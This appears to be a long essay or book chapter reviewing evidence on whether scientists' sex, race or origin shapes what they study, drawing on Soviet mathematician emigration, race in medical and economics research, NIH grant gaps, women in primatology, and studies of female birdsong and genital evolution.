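Exposure does not always draw people toward the newcomers' subjects. *When Sarah Meets Lawrence* (Calkins, Binder and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the share of women students at US women's colleges majoring in science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell by nearly a third when the colleges admitted men. The best evidence on researchers comes from mathematics after the collapse of the Soviet Union.

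More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, emigrated after 1992, and around a third settled in the United States. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied how American mathematicians responded. The newcomers increased the number of mathematicians in the country by only 1.1%, but their earlier papers equaled 3.4% of American output.

After decades of little contact with the West, Soviet mathematicians had specialized in different areas from Americans. Partial and ordinary differential equations made up almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s and about 5% of American ones. Borjas and Doran called the ten largest Soviet fields "Soviet-style" and the other 63 fields "American-style". American mathematicians had chosen their specialties before anyone expected the borders to open, so it was largely luck whether the newcomers worked in the same fields.

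In theory, the newcomers could have made the Soviet-style fields either more or less attractive. New colleagues bring ideas that help everyone nearby, but they also compete for jobs, attention and easy problems. Borjas and Doran write the change in the productivity of Soviet-style work relative to American-style work as

(θ − 1/σ) × (m_S − m_A),

where m_S and m_A are the percentage increases in the number of mathematicians in the two kinds of field. θ measures how much a field's members gain from its new ideas, and 1/σ how much they lose from the additional competition. If θ is larger, the influx makes Soviet-style work more productive by comparison, and if 1/σ is larger, it makes it less so.

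Changing fields also sets a mathematician back by some amount, C, because they must learn new techniques and find new collaborators. Suppose γ is the net effect of the influx on one person's productivity in the Soviet-style fields. Someone already working there leaves only if γ is below −C, and someone outside moves in only if γ is above C. A large movement in either direction therefore implies an effect larger than C.

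Borjas and Doran used the American Mathematical Society's records of 711,497 papers by 78,684 American mathematicians from 1940 to 2009. They grouped the mathematicians by whether their first paper, usually from their doctoral dissertation, was in a Soviet-style field. For those who had started in a Soviet-style field before 1992, the chance that a later paper was in an American-style field was 30% to 35% before the Soviet mathematicians arrived. It then began to rise and reached about 50% by 2005. Mathematicians who had started in American-style fields wrote Soviet-style papers about 20% of the time, both before and after the Soviet mathematicians arrived.

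With controls, mathematicians in Soviet-style fields became about 12 percentage points more likely to publish outside the newcomers' fields, relative to other mathematicians. Younger and less productive mathematicians were the most likely to move. New mathematicians also became less likely to start in Soviet-style fields, which accounted for 32% of first papers before 1992 and 25% afterward.

The end of the Cold War brought the newcomers, but it could also have reduced American demand for some of the same mathematics, for instance if military funders lost interest in it. American mathematicians would then have left those fields even if nobody had arrived. The evidence on productivity points toward competition, however. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that the total output of the Americans already in the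 field shrank, that the newcomers filled the gap, and that there was no sign that mathematics as a whole grew much.

The newcomers probably lowered the share of American mathematics papers in Soviet-style fields, even though they specialized in those fields. After migrating, they wrote 41% of their papers in Soviet-style fields, compared with about 32% for American incumbents. Because they added only about 3% to output, this difference would raise the fields' share of all papers by roughly 0.3 percentage points. Over the same period, the share of incumbents' papers in those fields fell from 33.4% to 31.6%. If the newcomers caused even a fifth of that fall, it would have canceled out the increase.

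These mathematicians also had different reasons for preferring their topics than women in medicine do. They worked on differential equations because of their training, not because such problems affect Russians more than Americans. Their case is evidence about how incumbents respond to newcomers, whatever the reason for the newcomers' interests.

Competition is the most likely reason that American mathematicians and Yale's professors responded in opposite ways. Undergraduates do not compete with professors for posts or space in journals, and only about 3% of papers were related to gender, which left plenty of room for more. The Soviet mathematicians were established researchers who entered fields that already made up about a third of American mathematics. Women who join a field as researchers may bring new questions but also compete with the men already there, so their effect on men's topics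 could go either way and probably depends on how crowded the topic is. In women's health, Koning's team saw little sign that women inventors had driven men out.

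## Does the pattern hold for race?

*Investigator racial diversity and clinical trial participation* (Alsan, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Black Americans are 13% of the US population but fewer than 4% of NIH-funded researchers and about 5% of clinical trial participants. If scientists tend to study problems that affect people like themselves, a shortage of Black scientists should lead to too little research on Black patients. Studies of medical researchers support this idea, but the largest study of economics dissertations does not. The evidence on race is more limited than the evidence on sex, and most of it depends on guessing researchers' race from their names.

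### Black scientists and Black patients

The main evidence from medicine comes from the economist Gaia Dossi's *Race and Science*, which combines US patents, medical articles, clinical trials and research grants with data on how common each surname is among Americans of different races. It is the first chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Essays in labour economics and innovation* (2024). As of May 2026, it was still listed as a working paper dated June 2024 and had not appeared in a journal.

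Dossi found that Black and white scientists were each more likely to study diseases that are common among people of their own race. Whatever the disease, Black scientists were also three times as likely as others to design trials that included Black participants, and twice as likely to write articles about Black people. Both gaps are wider than the 35% gap between women's and men's patents.

Even a wide gap does not produce a large composition effect if the group is small. Suppose Black researchers' share of trial leaders rose from 4% to 13%, the total number of trials stayed the same, and Black researchers still designed trials with Black participants at three times everyone else's rate. The number of such trials would rise by about 17%. For articles focused on Black people, which Black scientists are twice as likely to publish, the same change would add about 9%. Koning's team calculated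 a 12% gain from equal numbers of women and men inventors. The gap in that case was much narrower, but the change in membership was much larger.

Some of the threefold gap in the trial figure may also reflect where Black scientists work rather than what they want to find out. A researcher at a hospital in a mostly Black neighborhood will enroll Black patients whatever the trial is about, and Black scientists may more often work at such hospitals.

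### Ancestry and HIV

Black scientists might study diseases common among Black people for reasons that have little to do with their own race. Poverty makes some diseases more common among Black Americans, and doctors who trained in poor neighborhoods may become interested in them whatever their race. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a disease may stay common in a group because few people have studied it.

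Dossi addressed this by looking at diseases that are more common in one group because the genes behind them gave its ancestors an evolutionary advantage where they lived. Sickle cell disease is the textbook example. One copy of the gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause the disease, so it is most common among people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, including much of Africa. Today's incomes and past research budgets did not create that pattern. If Black scientists still work more on the diseases that follow Black ancestry, and white scientists on those that follow white ancestry, the most likely reason is that researchers' own race affects their choice of topic.

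The sickle cell evidence does not show how the effect works, because only the frequency of the disease is independent of other causes. Black scientists may study the disease because they have relatives with it, but hospitals with sickle cell clinics may also prefer to hire Black doctors, or senior colleagues may steer Black students toward the subject. Some Black students may have gone into science to work on it. These explanations have different implications for what newly recruited Black scientists would study.

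Dossi's other causal step used a change in HIV deaths among Black Americans relative to white Americans that came from outside the research system. She found that a disease's relative frequency in the two groups affects the direction of research. This is an effect of disease burden, the illness and death a disease causes in a group, and not of researchers' race. Scientists of any race might respond to that burden because patients need help or because funders offer money, so a field with no Black researchers could pay more attention to Black patients when their death rate rose. Only the ancestry step bears directly on what would happen if the field's composition changed.

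Dossi also built a model in which people choose the occupation that suits their talents but face racial barriers. In the model, removing those barriers raises the number of inventors by about 10%. Like the cost-of-living estimates from Einiö's team, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and it concerns how much people invent more than what they invent.

### What surnames miss

Surnames are a weak guide to race in the United States because many, such as Williams and Johnson, are common among both Black and white Americans. Antman, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Diversity and Economic Research*, used software to infer race from authors' names. They note that such programs are fairly reliable when they label someone Black or Hispanic but miss many Black and Hispanic people.

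If the errors are random, failing to identify some Black scientists has little effect on a comparison of averages. The programs mostly count them as white, and the white group is so large that a few extra members barely change its average. Wrongly labeling white scientists as Black distorts the comparison more. If half of the scientists whom a surname method classed as Black were really white, a true fivefold gap would look threefold. Random errors of this kind would make Dossi's figures too low.

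But the errors are probably not random. West African names identify a person as Black much more clearly than a name like Williams does, so a surname method may give too much weight to recent immigrants and their children. A doctor who grew up in Nigeria may have treated sickle cell patients there before moving, and her choice of topic is a poor guide to what the descendants of enslaved Americans would study. A surname also doesn't show whether someone thinks of herself as Black, which matters if identity draws researchers to a topic.

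### Do Black patients prefer trials led by Black scientists?

Alsan and colleagues avoided having to guess researchers' race by running an experiment with photographs. In February 2022 they recruited 323 US-born Black adults aged 25 to 64 from an online survey panel and showed each one a picture of a real NIH investigator. They randomized the investigator's race and sex, using photographs of 12 Black and 18 white scientists. Respondents rated, on a ten-point scale, their interest in joining a study led by that investigator to prevent a disease affecting people in their community.

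Respondents who saw a Black investigator were 12.6% more interested than those who saw a white one, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.09 to 0.61). The difference persisted when Alsan and colleagues left out the 6% of respondents who mentioned race or sex when asked what the survey was about, and when they dropped each investigator in turn.

Having an investigator of the same sex made no difference (−0.01 standard deviations, with an interval of about −0.22 to 0.20). This may help explain why, in the trials Gupta's team studied, those led by women enrolled more women. If patients do not much care about the leader's sex, the reason may be the staff who recruit them or the kind of trial women choose to run. But the survey sampled only Black adults online, so it cannot show whether the result holds for everyone.

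Trust seems to partly explain the effect of race. When the team accounted for how trustworthy respondents found the investigator, the effect shrank by about a third, and perceived attractiveness had a similar influence. But respondents gave these ratings after saying whether they would join, so some may have rated the investigator to fit their answer.

The experiment measured stated interest, and people who say in a survey that they are interested may still not enroll. The team also cautioned that more diverse investigators are unlikely to be a complete solution, according to *Harvard Study Finds Black Americans Are More Likely to Participate* in *The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education*.

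Enrolling more Black participants would not by itself change the research agenda either, since a Black investigator could run the same drug trial as a white one. It would make it easier to test whether a drug works equally well in Black patients, which researchers seldom do. Alsan and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which fewer than 20% of trials reported treatment effects or side effects for Black patients. In a 1,736-person trial of the Alzheimer's drug donanemab, only 19 Black participants received the drug, far too few for a useful comparison.

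### Economists who did not study race more

Economists have less of a biological reason to study their own group, but economics covers the wages, schooling and wealth of racial groups. Antman and colleagues looked for a link between an author's race and their topic in 31,223 economics dissertations from 1991 to 2021. Each dissertation has one author, so they did not have to divide credit among co-authors of different races. They counted a dissertation as being about race if it carried the standard economics subject code for minorities, races, indigenous peoples and immigrants.

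In the raw figures, Black authors were somewhat more likely than others to write about race, but the groups were generally within a percentage point of each other. The difference disappeared when the team compared graduates of the same university and adjusted for the year. The ranges below are calculated from the team's rounded standard errors.

| Authors | Compared with | Difference in chance of writing about race, percentage points | 95% range |
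|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.9 |
| Hispanic | White | −0.5 | −1.1 to 0.1 |
| Asian | White | −1.3 | −1.7 to −0.9 |
| Women | Men | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

About 2% of the dissertations were about race, so a doubling of the rate among Black authors, as Dossi found for medical articles, would fall well outside the range in the first row. Earlier studies found that Black economists concentrated on labor economics and made up a significant share of those writing about racial inequality. Those studies mostly used lists of known Black academics, who may differ from everyone who earns a doctorate.

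Antman's team could not tell American students from foreign ones, so their results may miss another way that researchers study their own groups. Black and Hispanic authors were more likely than white authors to write about development economics, the study of poorer countries. A Ghanaian student who writes about Ghanaian farmers is studying her own group, but the race code usually won't capture that. The team also points out that limits on the research open to minority students could explain the result as well as the students' own interests could.

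Economics dissertations on race became more common while Black authors' share of all dissertations stayed at around 2%. Fewer than 0.6% of dissertations were about race in the mid-1990s, compared with about 7% in 2021 on the team's broader measure. Even if every Black author in 2021 had written about race, they would have produced less than a third of that year's dissertations on the subject. The software probably undercounts Black authors, but it would have to miss most of them to change the conclusion that other economists wrote many of these dissertations.

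### Proposals that do not win grants

Black researchers who choose different topics still need money to pursue them. In 2011, Ginther and colleagues found that Black applicants were 13 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win investigator-initiated grants from NIH. According to Alsan's team, the gap has since narrowed but not closed.

In 2019, Hoppe and colleagues at NIH published an analysis of about 157,000 grant applications from 2011 to 2015, examining how much of the funding gap between Black and white scientists came from the topics they proposed. As Ashley Yeager reported in *Study Topic Influences Funding Disparity for Black Scientists*, Black scientists tended to propose clinical research on communities or populations, while grant winners tended to study cells and molecules. White applicants won funding at 1.7 times the rate of Black applicants, and the difference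 in topics accounted for 20% of the gap.

Later reanalyses differ on whether the topics themselves or the NIH institutes that handled the applications were responsible. NIH has more than twenty institutes and centers with separate budgets, and some can fund a larger share of their applications than others. Suppose one institute funds 20% of its applications and another funds 10%, regardless of topic. If 80% of community health proposals go to the second institute and 80% of molecular proposals go to the first, 12% of community health proposals and 18% of molecular proposals will be funded, even if no reviewer scores a proposal lower because of its topic.

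A Black scientist who wants to study community health has the same chance of a grant under either explanation, but the two explanations call for different remedies. If reviewers are biased against community research, training them to value it would help. If the institutes' budgets are the cause, only more money for the poorer institutes would help, and Congress largely decides how much each one receives.

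The funding gap also weakens any effect of having more Black scientists on what gets studied. At the award rates from 2011 to 2015, if Black scientists submitted 10% of the applications, they would receive only about 6% of the grants. Four-fifths of the gap remains after accounting for topic, so persuading Black scientists to propose more popular subjects would not close it. That change would also remove the difference in topics that was supposed to change the research agenda.

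### Does research on race pay in economics?

Economists can write about race without a large grant, but they need to publish. *Race-related Research in Economics* (Advani, Ash and colleagues, 2025) used keywords to classify 225,000 articles from 1960 to 2020. The share related to race peaked at 2.9% in the mid-1970s and is now around 2%. An earlier comparison of disciplines by Advani and colleagues found that the share in sociology has exceeded 12% in the last decade. Among economics articles on race, the share focused on Black people fell from about half in the 1970s to 20% in the 2010s, and most of the rest now concern minorities in general.

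A lack of rewards could explain why so few economists study race. Advani, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives to Produce Race-related Research*, tracked 22,056 working papers posted from 1974 to 2015 by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists. Papers related to race were less likely than others to be published in any journal, and those published in economics journals tended to appear in lower-ranked ones. But when the team compared papers in the same field by authors with similar affiliations, the differences largely disappeared, and papers on race were slightly more likely to appear in a top journal. An earlier version, *Race-related Research in Economics* (2024), reported no worse outcomes for papers on race in any field. The 2025 paper separates the raw and adjusted figures more clearly.

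Whether the raw or the adjusted comparison is more relevant depends on what the economist would otherwise have written. For a labor economist choosing between a paper on Black workers' wages and one on the minimum wage, the adjusted comparison applies, and it shows no penalty for writing about race. For a student choosing between careers in labor economics and macroeconomics, the raw comparison may be closer to the truth. As with the NIH institutes, adjusting for where research on a topic happens can hide part of the disadvantage of choosing that topic.

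Even the adjusted result leaves out economists who gave up on studying race before writing anything. Advani's team found that the working papers on race were easier to read than others, and took this as a sign of selection. If only the best-prepared authors attempt such papers, or if they polish them more because they expect resistance, the papers may succeed as often as others despite being held to a higher standard.

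The author's race may matter separately from the topic. A research summary by the Institute for Gender and the Economy at the University of Toronto (GATE, 2025) reports that papers by non-white economists receive about 5% fewer citations, and nearly 10% fewer in top journals. Fewer citations would slow the spread of their ideas, and that spread is one of the main ways a small group could change a field. The pattern may extend beyond economics. An analysis of 1.2 million doctoral dissertations, described in *Racial Attention Deficit*, found that researchers from underrepresented groups introduced new ideas at higher rates but that other scholars took up those ideas less often.

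New topics can also survive in one part of a discipline without spreading to the rest. Black economists and others who thought mainstream journals were closed to work on race founded the *Review of Black Political Economy*, and Advani and colleagues classed 67% of its articles in the 2010s as related to race. At least 7% of the working papers in labor economics, urban economics and economic history were on race, but only about 0.35% of those in macroeconomics, the largest field in the series. Black economists who join one of the first three fields add to existing work on race, and their arrival need not change what macroeconomists study.

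### When a neglected topic attracts money

When a topic starts to attract money, it also attracts established researchers. *'Health equity tourists'*, a report featured by the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing, describes white scholars moving into research on racial differences in health. Some scientists of color fear that the newcomers will take grants in one of the few areas of academic medicine that scientists of color have long led. "If we're not getting funded, we're not going to get promoted," said Whitney Sewell of Harvard Medical School, who studies HIV prevention in Black women.

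The report is journalism and does not count who lost grants to whom. Its concern resembles the one in the case of the Soviet mathematicians, except that here the incumbents are often Black and the newcomers are well-connected white researchers. Research on Black patients could then grow while Black scientists' share of it fell, and a study that compared only the field's overall composition with its topics would miss this. The 2025 word lists, which included "racial justice", give scientists of any race a reason to describe such work differently or avoid it.

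## Did women change what primatologists study?

Primatology, the study of monkeys, apes and their relatives, is one of the best-known examples of women changing a science, even though a woman who studies female baboons has little more than her sex in common with them. By contrast, a woman who works on menopause, or a Black doctor who works on sickle cell disease, may be studying a condition that they or their relatives will have.

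Until about 1970, most Western accounts of monkey society were about males. By the mid-1980s, primatologists were describing females who competed for rank, formed alliances, chose their mates and held groups together. Women did much of this work. But male scientists in Japan had made some of the discoveries earlier, and new methods and theories were drawing attention to females in the same years.

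### A society of males

The British anatomist Solly Zuckerman presented an early version of the older view in 1932. He relied heavily on a colony of hamadryas baboons at London Zoo, where males fought over a small number of females and killed many of them. He concluded that sexual attraction held primate groups together.

In 1959 two American anthropologists, Sherwood Washburn and Irven DeVore, watched savanna baboons in Kenya and described a troop organized around a few large males. These males formed alliances, broke up fights, faced predators and had first claim on food and mates. Mothers and infants stayed near them in the middle of the troop. Many anthropologists thought early humans had lived on similar grassland, so the baboons seemed to show how human society began.

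In *Primatology Is Politics by Other Means* (1984), a history based partly on interviews with primatologists, Haraway calls the male orientation of DeVore's baboon study notorious. The study supported the "man the hunter" research program, which traced human origins to men's activities, and became the standard source on baboons for school textbooks.

Bias could enter through the categories researchers chose before they observed any animals. Haraway quotes a complaint by the zoologist Thelma Rowell that researchers sorted males into a series of life stages, partly by social position, but sorted females only into juveniles and those old enough to breed. Rowell called this a "dual standard" and thought it had delayed the understanding of primate society. A researcher using these categories could not have found out whether older adult females behaved differently from younger ones.

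### What five women found

In the early 1960s Rowell studied olive baboons in a Ugandan forest. Males moved between troops while females stayed, and the older females usually decided where the troop went. When something alarmed the baboons, the big males ran ahead of the others instead of forming a rear guard, and mothers carrying infants came last. Rowell also compared wild baboons with caged ones and argued that crowding and feeding produced much of the strict hierarchy that other researchers had reported.

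Shirley Strum began watching olive baboons near Gilgil, Kenya, in 1972. She found that females' ranks were stable while males' ranks kept changing, and that the most aggressive males, often newcomers, did not mate the most. Males who had lived in the troop longer mated more, because they had built relationships with its females and young.

Jeanne Altmann studied yellow baboons in Amboseli, Kenya. In her 1980 book *Baboon Mothers and Infants*, she measured how mothers divided their day and showed that they had to fit infant care around many hours of walking and feeding. Haraway (1989) called this "dual career mothering" in a chapter title of *Primate Visions*. Altmann treated motherhood as a problem of time and energy that mothers could solve well or badly, whereas earlier writers had tended to treat it as instinct.

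In 1985, Barbara Smuts, who also worked near Gilgil, described friendships between female and male olive baboons. A female typically had one or a few males who stayed near her, groomed with her and defended her and her infant. These males were also more likely to mate with her later, which gave females some influence over which males succeeded.

Sarah Hrdy studied Hanuman langurs, which are leaf-eating monkeys, at Mount Abu in India. According to Bartels (2026), in *The Humanity of Primates*, a lecture on overpopulation drew her to langurs, because people thought crowding made the males kill infants. Hrdy concluded that killing infants was a reproductive strategy for males, since a mother who loses her infant can conceive again sooner. She also found that females jointly defended infants and mated with males from outside the group, even while pregnant. She proposed that these matings protected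 the young by confusing males about paternity.

Hrdy's 1977 book gave males and females equal space. Reviewers wrote mainly about the males, so she wrote another book, *The Woman That Never Evolved* (1981), about the females.

Accounts of Hrdy's motives differ. Keriann McGoogan, a primatologist who has written a history of women in the field, told The Persistent that the feminist movement had made Hrdy want to study female primates. Hrdy told Bartels that she had "simply wanted to be a better scientist". But she also told the science writer Angela Saini, in Prospect's *Bluebirds, babies, and orgasms* (2017), that everything she is interested in starts out as personal. These recollections date from decades later. Hrdy's first question about langurs concerned the males, so selection in its simplest form does not fit her case.

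Many of the best-known findings by women in primatology aren't about females. Jane Goodall's most famous discoveries, for example, were that chimpanzees make tools and eat meat. Women may have changed primatology partly by bringing more people and more patience to it, and not only by choosing topics that concern their own sex.

### Watching every animal for the same time

Altmann's most influential contribution was a method for observing animals. Field researchers had often written down whatever caught their attention, a practice she called ad libitum sampling. Male baboons are about twice the size of females and fight noisily, so they attracted more attention.

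In a 1974 paper, Altmann compared the available ways of recording behavior and set out when each could support a statistical conclusion. In one of them, focal-animal sampling, the observer chooses an animal in advance, follows it for a fixed period, such as 15 minutes, and records every instance of the behaviors on a list. The observer also notes how long the animal was in view, then moves to the next animal on the schedule. Dividing the number of events by the time in view gives a rate for each animal, so researchers can compare animals fairly.

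Suppose a troop has 8 adult males and 20 adult females. Each male starts one fight an hour, and each female starts one every two hours. An observer taking notes ad libitum notices 80% of the fights that males start but only 20% of those that females start. The observer then watches each animal for ten hours.

| | Started by males | Started by females | Males' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fights per hour | 8 | 10 | 44% |
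| Fights noted per hour, ad libitum | 6.4 | 2 | 76% |
| Fights noted in ten focal hours per animal | 80 | 100 | 44% |

In the ad libitum notes, males appear to start three-quarters of the fights, but females actually start more than half. Focal sampling gives the right answer even if the observer finds males more interesting, because the observer follows a schedule of which animal to watch. It also puts 200 of the 280 hours of observation on females, since most of the adults are female. Most monkey groups have more adult females than males, so watching each animal for an equal time produces a lot of data on females.

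The method cannot correct a biased plan, such as one that uses only males as focal animals or leaves a behavior off the list of those to record. ProSocial World's *From Objective Science to Situated Perspectives* (2026), by three primatologists, argues that strict standards for valid data discouraged researchers from reporting same-sex sexual behavior that many of them had seen.

Haraway calls Altmann's 1974 paper one of the most cited in field primatology. Altmann did not yet have a doctorate, and conference organizers rarely invited her without her husband Stuart, who was also a primatologist. She changed how men and women across the field worked, though she held no post that let her set rules. But as far as the paper shows, her reasons were statistical, and a man who cared about statistics could have written it. Its effect on the study of females was partly a by-product.

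### Was it feminist science?

Haraway reads accounts of monkeys and apes as stories about the origin of human society, and she thinks women and men alike use Western ideas about nature, sex and politics to tell them. She argues that women made the old story harder to tell by adding competing ones, not that they replaced men's errors with the truth.

One of Haraway's examples is *Female Primates* (1984), a collection by 21 women and one man. In the introduction, the primatologist Jane Lancaster pointed out that females also compete for rank, wander, initiate sex and have high energy needs. Haraway thought this resembled a liberal society's ideal citizen, who is mobile, competitive and independent. If she is right, the women brought their own assumptions to the field and described female primates as somewhat more like modern professional women than they were.

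A senior male scientist told Haraway that a researcher's sex mattered, but that many other variables outweighed it. She rejected treating sex as a variable at all, so we cannot learn from her history how large its effect was. She did list other things that can change the stories in a field, including ways of recording data, the choice of species, neighboring sciences, the women's movement and new governments in East Africa. Anyone trying to measure the effect of women researchers would have to treat these as rival explanations.

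Primatologists vehemently opposed Donna Haraway's *Primate Visions*, according to *The Reflexive Primatologist*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science. According to a ProSocial World essay, many critics misread Haraway as denying that primatologists discover facts about real animals.

In the 1990s, the Canadian primatologist Linda Fedigan asked whether primatology was a feminist science. She compared the field with feminist scholars' criteria for such a science, including attention to the female point of view and awareness of one's own assumptions. Primatology met many of them, yet most primatologists, including many women, did not call themselves feminists. *Observing Primates*, a chapter for a handbook of feminist philosophy of science, attributes the field's more complex view of primates to its openness to feminist values and varied approaches.

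Sex and feminism can have separate effects on what a researcher studies, as sex and political party did among inventors. According to ProSocial World, identity alone does not give anyone a feminist perspective, and people in token positions may feel more pressure to conform.

Feminist women also disagreed with each other about the science. In 1981 the anthropologist Owen Lovejoy proposed that early humans began to walk upright because males carried food to faithful mates. Hrdy and another anthropologist, Adrienne Zihlman, both attacked the theory. Zihlman used pygmy chimpanzees (bonobos) as her model and described early human females as active food gatherers who moved around with their infants. Hrdy argued from natural selection that monogamy was a poor strategy for males and that females used sex to get help from them. Haraway describes the two women's approaches to science as sharply opposed.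 Both wanted to explain what females did, but their sex did not determine their explanations.

Strum and Fedigan organized a meeting in Teresópolis, Brazil, in June 1996 to examine the evidence. They wrote on the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Changing Images of Primate Societies* page that people had often asserted but "never systematically examined" the claims that interpretations of primate society had shifted significantly and that women scientists had played a major role in the shift. The 23 participants compared primatology with anthropology, psychology and zoology, and compared its traditions in different countries. They considered theory, methods, the growing number of women, and popular culture.

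The meeting led to *Primate Encounters* (2000), a book that combines chapters with e-mail debates, including one on whether sociobiology and women had made a difference. It has the same weakness as the histories of women's health policy, since several contributors, including Rowell and the two organizers, were judging changes they had helped to make. Its comparison between countries is more useful, because some national traditions had few women.

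### Japanese macaques, long studies and sociobiology

Japanese primatology is the best evidence against giving women most of the credit. From 1948, Kinji Imanishi and his students at Kyoto University studied wild Japanese macaques. They learned to recognize each monkey, gave many of them names, and fed them to make them easier to watch. By the late 1950s, Shunzo Kawamura and Masao Kawai had found that a young macaque's rank depended on its mother's, so families of related females ranked above or below one another. The group had also begun to trace how new habits, such as washing sweet potatoes, spread through families.

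Nearly all of these scientists were men. Even in 1977–78, women were only 9% of the Japanese members of the International Primatological Society, compared with 22% of the American members, by Haraway's count. So a field with very few women discovered that female kinship organizes a monkey society before most of the Western revisions began. Women in Japan did contribute, though. Satsue Mito, a local schoolteacher, was the first to notice the young female who washed her potatoes.

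The Japanese group kept part of the older picture, describing troops with leading males at the center and younger males at the edge. Later Japanese researchers suspected that feeding the monkeys had exaggerated this arrangement, since it concentrates them around a small area worth fighting over.

Western researchers had access to much of this work from 1965, when Stuart Altmann edited a book of translations. But according to ProSocial World, Western primatologists were slow to acknowledge the Japanese tradition. If they had read it more closely, they might have revised their picture of female society sooner, whether they were men or women. Haraway's 1984 essay did more than any other history to shape the debate about women, but it leaves out Japanese and Indian primatology, and with them the strongest counterexample.

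**Long-term field sites.** In baboons and macaques, males usually leave the group they were born in and females stay. A researcher who watches for a few months sees which males are winning fights at the time, but it takes years to see males come and go while the same families of females remain. At Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico with a colony of rhesus macaques, people kept records of every animal's mother, and a male researcher, Donald Sade, had shown by the late 1960s that rank ran in female families there too.

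According to a 2002 review of *Primate Encounters* in the journal *Isis*, primates have had more observers, for longer, than any other vertebrates. That much observation would have revised some early conclusions by itself. But Goodall founded the site at Gombe in Tanzania, Strum ran one at Gilgil, and Jeanne Altmann built up Amboseli with her husband. Long studies and women's influence are therefore not always rival explanations, because women set up or ran some of the long studies.

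Louis Leakey, the fossil hunter who sponsored Goodall, Dian Fossey and Biruté Galdikas, believed that women made better observers than men. This was a stereotype, but it led him to send women into the field for years at a time. Their success attracted other women. McGoogan credits magazine coverage of the three with creating role models that most sciences lacked.

**Sociobiology.** In the 1970s many biologists began to explain social behavior by asking how it helped individuals pass on their genes. On this view each female had interests of her own, and a group was no longer a single unit that males defended for everyone's benefit. Robert Trivers argued in 1972 that the sex that invests more in its young becomes the scarce resource for which the other competes. Richard Wrangham later argued that among apes the distribution of food determines where females go, and that females determine where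 males go. Both theorists were men, and their theories gave researchers of either sex a reason to collect data on females.

However, sociobiology did not imply that females were active. Donald Symons used it in 1979 to argue that the female orgasm was a by-product of the male one. Hrdy replied that females differ greatly in how many young they raise, so natural selection must act on their sexual behavior as well. Lancaster's introduction to *Female Primates* also relied on sociobiology. The theory made females' strategies a respectable topic, but it did not ensure that anyone would study them.

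### Who studies singing females?

Historians can only use their judgment to weigh these explanations, but birdsong researchers have counted papers. Since Darwin, biologists have treated song mainly as a way for males to attract mates and defend territory, but females sing in about two-thirds of songbird species.

Haines and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Diversity in Science*, searched for papers with "female song" or "female singing" in the title or abstract. They matched each one to a paper on birdsong in general from the same journal, as close as possible in date. If that journal had no such paper, they used one from a similar journal.

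| First authors who were women | Papers on female song | Papers on birdsong in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1996 | 6 of 21 (29%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| 1997–2016 | 40 of 59 (68%) | 26 of 59 (44%) |

In the later period, women who wrote about birdsong were an estimated 2.7 times as likely as men to write about female song, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). With so few papers, the true figure could plausibly be between 1.3 and 5.7, but even the lower end is close to the 35% gap in patents. Among last authors the gap was smaller (42% against 27%) and not statistically significant.

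Haines's team checked the gender of two-thirds of the authors through personal acquaintance or pronouns on web pages. Their guesses from names and photographs had been right for 222 of the 223 authors they checked. Among first authors in this group, the gap was 68% to 47%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

The main weakness is that the team counted papers rather than people. If a few women wrote several papers each, the 40 papers reflect fewer independent choices than they seem to. Some of the papers came from one special issue of a journal, and editors often invite contributors they already know. The team members study female song themselves, which helped them identify people but also gave them an interest in the result.

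Nearly all the growth in papers on female song came from women, whose first-author papers rose from 6 in the earlier period to 40 in the later one. Men's rose only from 15 to 19. The arrival of more women explains only part of this growth. If women had been 2.7 times as likely as men to study female song throughout, the rise in their share of birdsong authors from 24% to 44% would have increased the number of papers on the subject by about 24%, whereas it nearly tripled. The general growth of publishing probably explains some of the increase, but women's interest must also have grown, since there is little sign that they were more likely than men to study female song before 1997.

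That pattern suggests a topic has to become visible before people choose it. In 1998 Naomi Langmore published a review of the functions of female song, which became one of the most cited papers on the subject. In 2014 a team of four women and one man reported that female song was widespread among songbirds and that their common ancestor probably had it. Young researchers of both sexes could then see that the subject had open questions, and women took it up more often than men did.

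Geography is a possible rival explanation. Female song seems to have disappeared in some species that migrate to breed in temperate regions. Many influential birdsong researchers worked in Europe and North America, so they may have heard fewer females sing. But geography can't explain every omission. The barn swallow breeds across most of North America, and researchers had published more than 1,000 papers on it before a 2020 study became the first to focus on the females' song, according to *Female Birds Sing, Too*, a Scientific American article by the team that did the study.

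### Genital evolution, where women's papers resembled men's

In many animals, male genitals evolve quickly into elaborate shapes. Biologists have attributed this to competition between males' sperm, female choice, or conflict between the sexes. All of these explanations involve the female's body, but many researchers measured only the male's.

Ah-King, Barron and Herberstein (2014), in *Genital Evolution*, examined 364 papers from 1989 to 2013. Of these, 49% covered only males, 8% only females and 44% both. The bias toward males seems to have grown after 2000, even though two biologists called for more attention to females in 2004.

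They then sorted 351 of the papers by the gender of the principal investigator. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Principal investigator | Papers | Males only | Females only | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 90 | 51.1% | 7.8% | 41.1% |
| Man | 261 | 46.4% | 8.0% | 45.6% |

Papers by women were less likely than papers by men to include females at all (49% against 54%). With 90 papers by women, the margin of error is about 12 points, so women could have had a lead of up to about 7 points, but a lead as large as the one among birdsong first authors is very unlikely. This result conflicts with the birdsong result less than it seems to, because Ah-King and colleagues classified papers by principal investigator, and the birdsong gap among senior authors was also unclear.

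Which sexes a paper covered depended much more on the question it asked than on the researcher's sex. More than 70% of papers on the "lock-and-key" theory, in which a male's genitals fit only females of his own species, covered males alone. Among papers on cryptic female choice, the theory that females influence which male's sperm fertilizes their eggs, only about 24% covered a single sex. William Eberhard, a man, did most to develop that theory. Ah-King's team writes that researchers paid more attention to female genitals after he wrote about it in detail.

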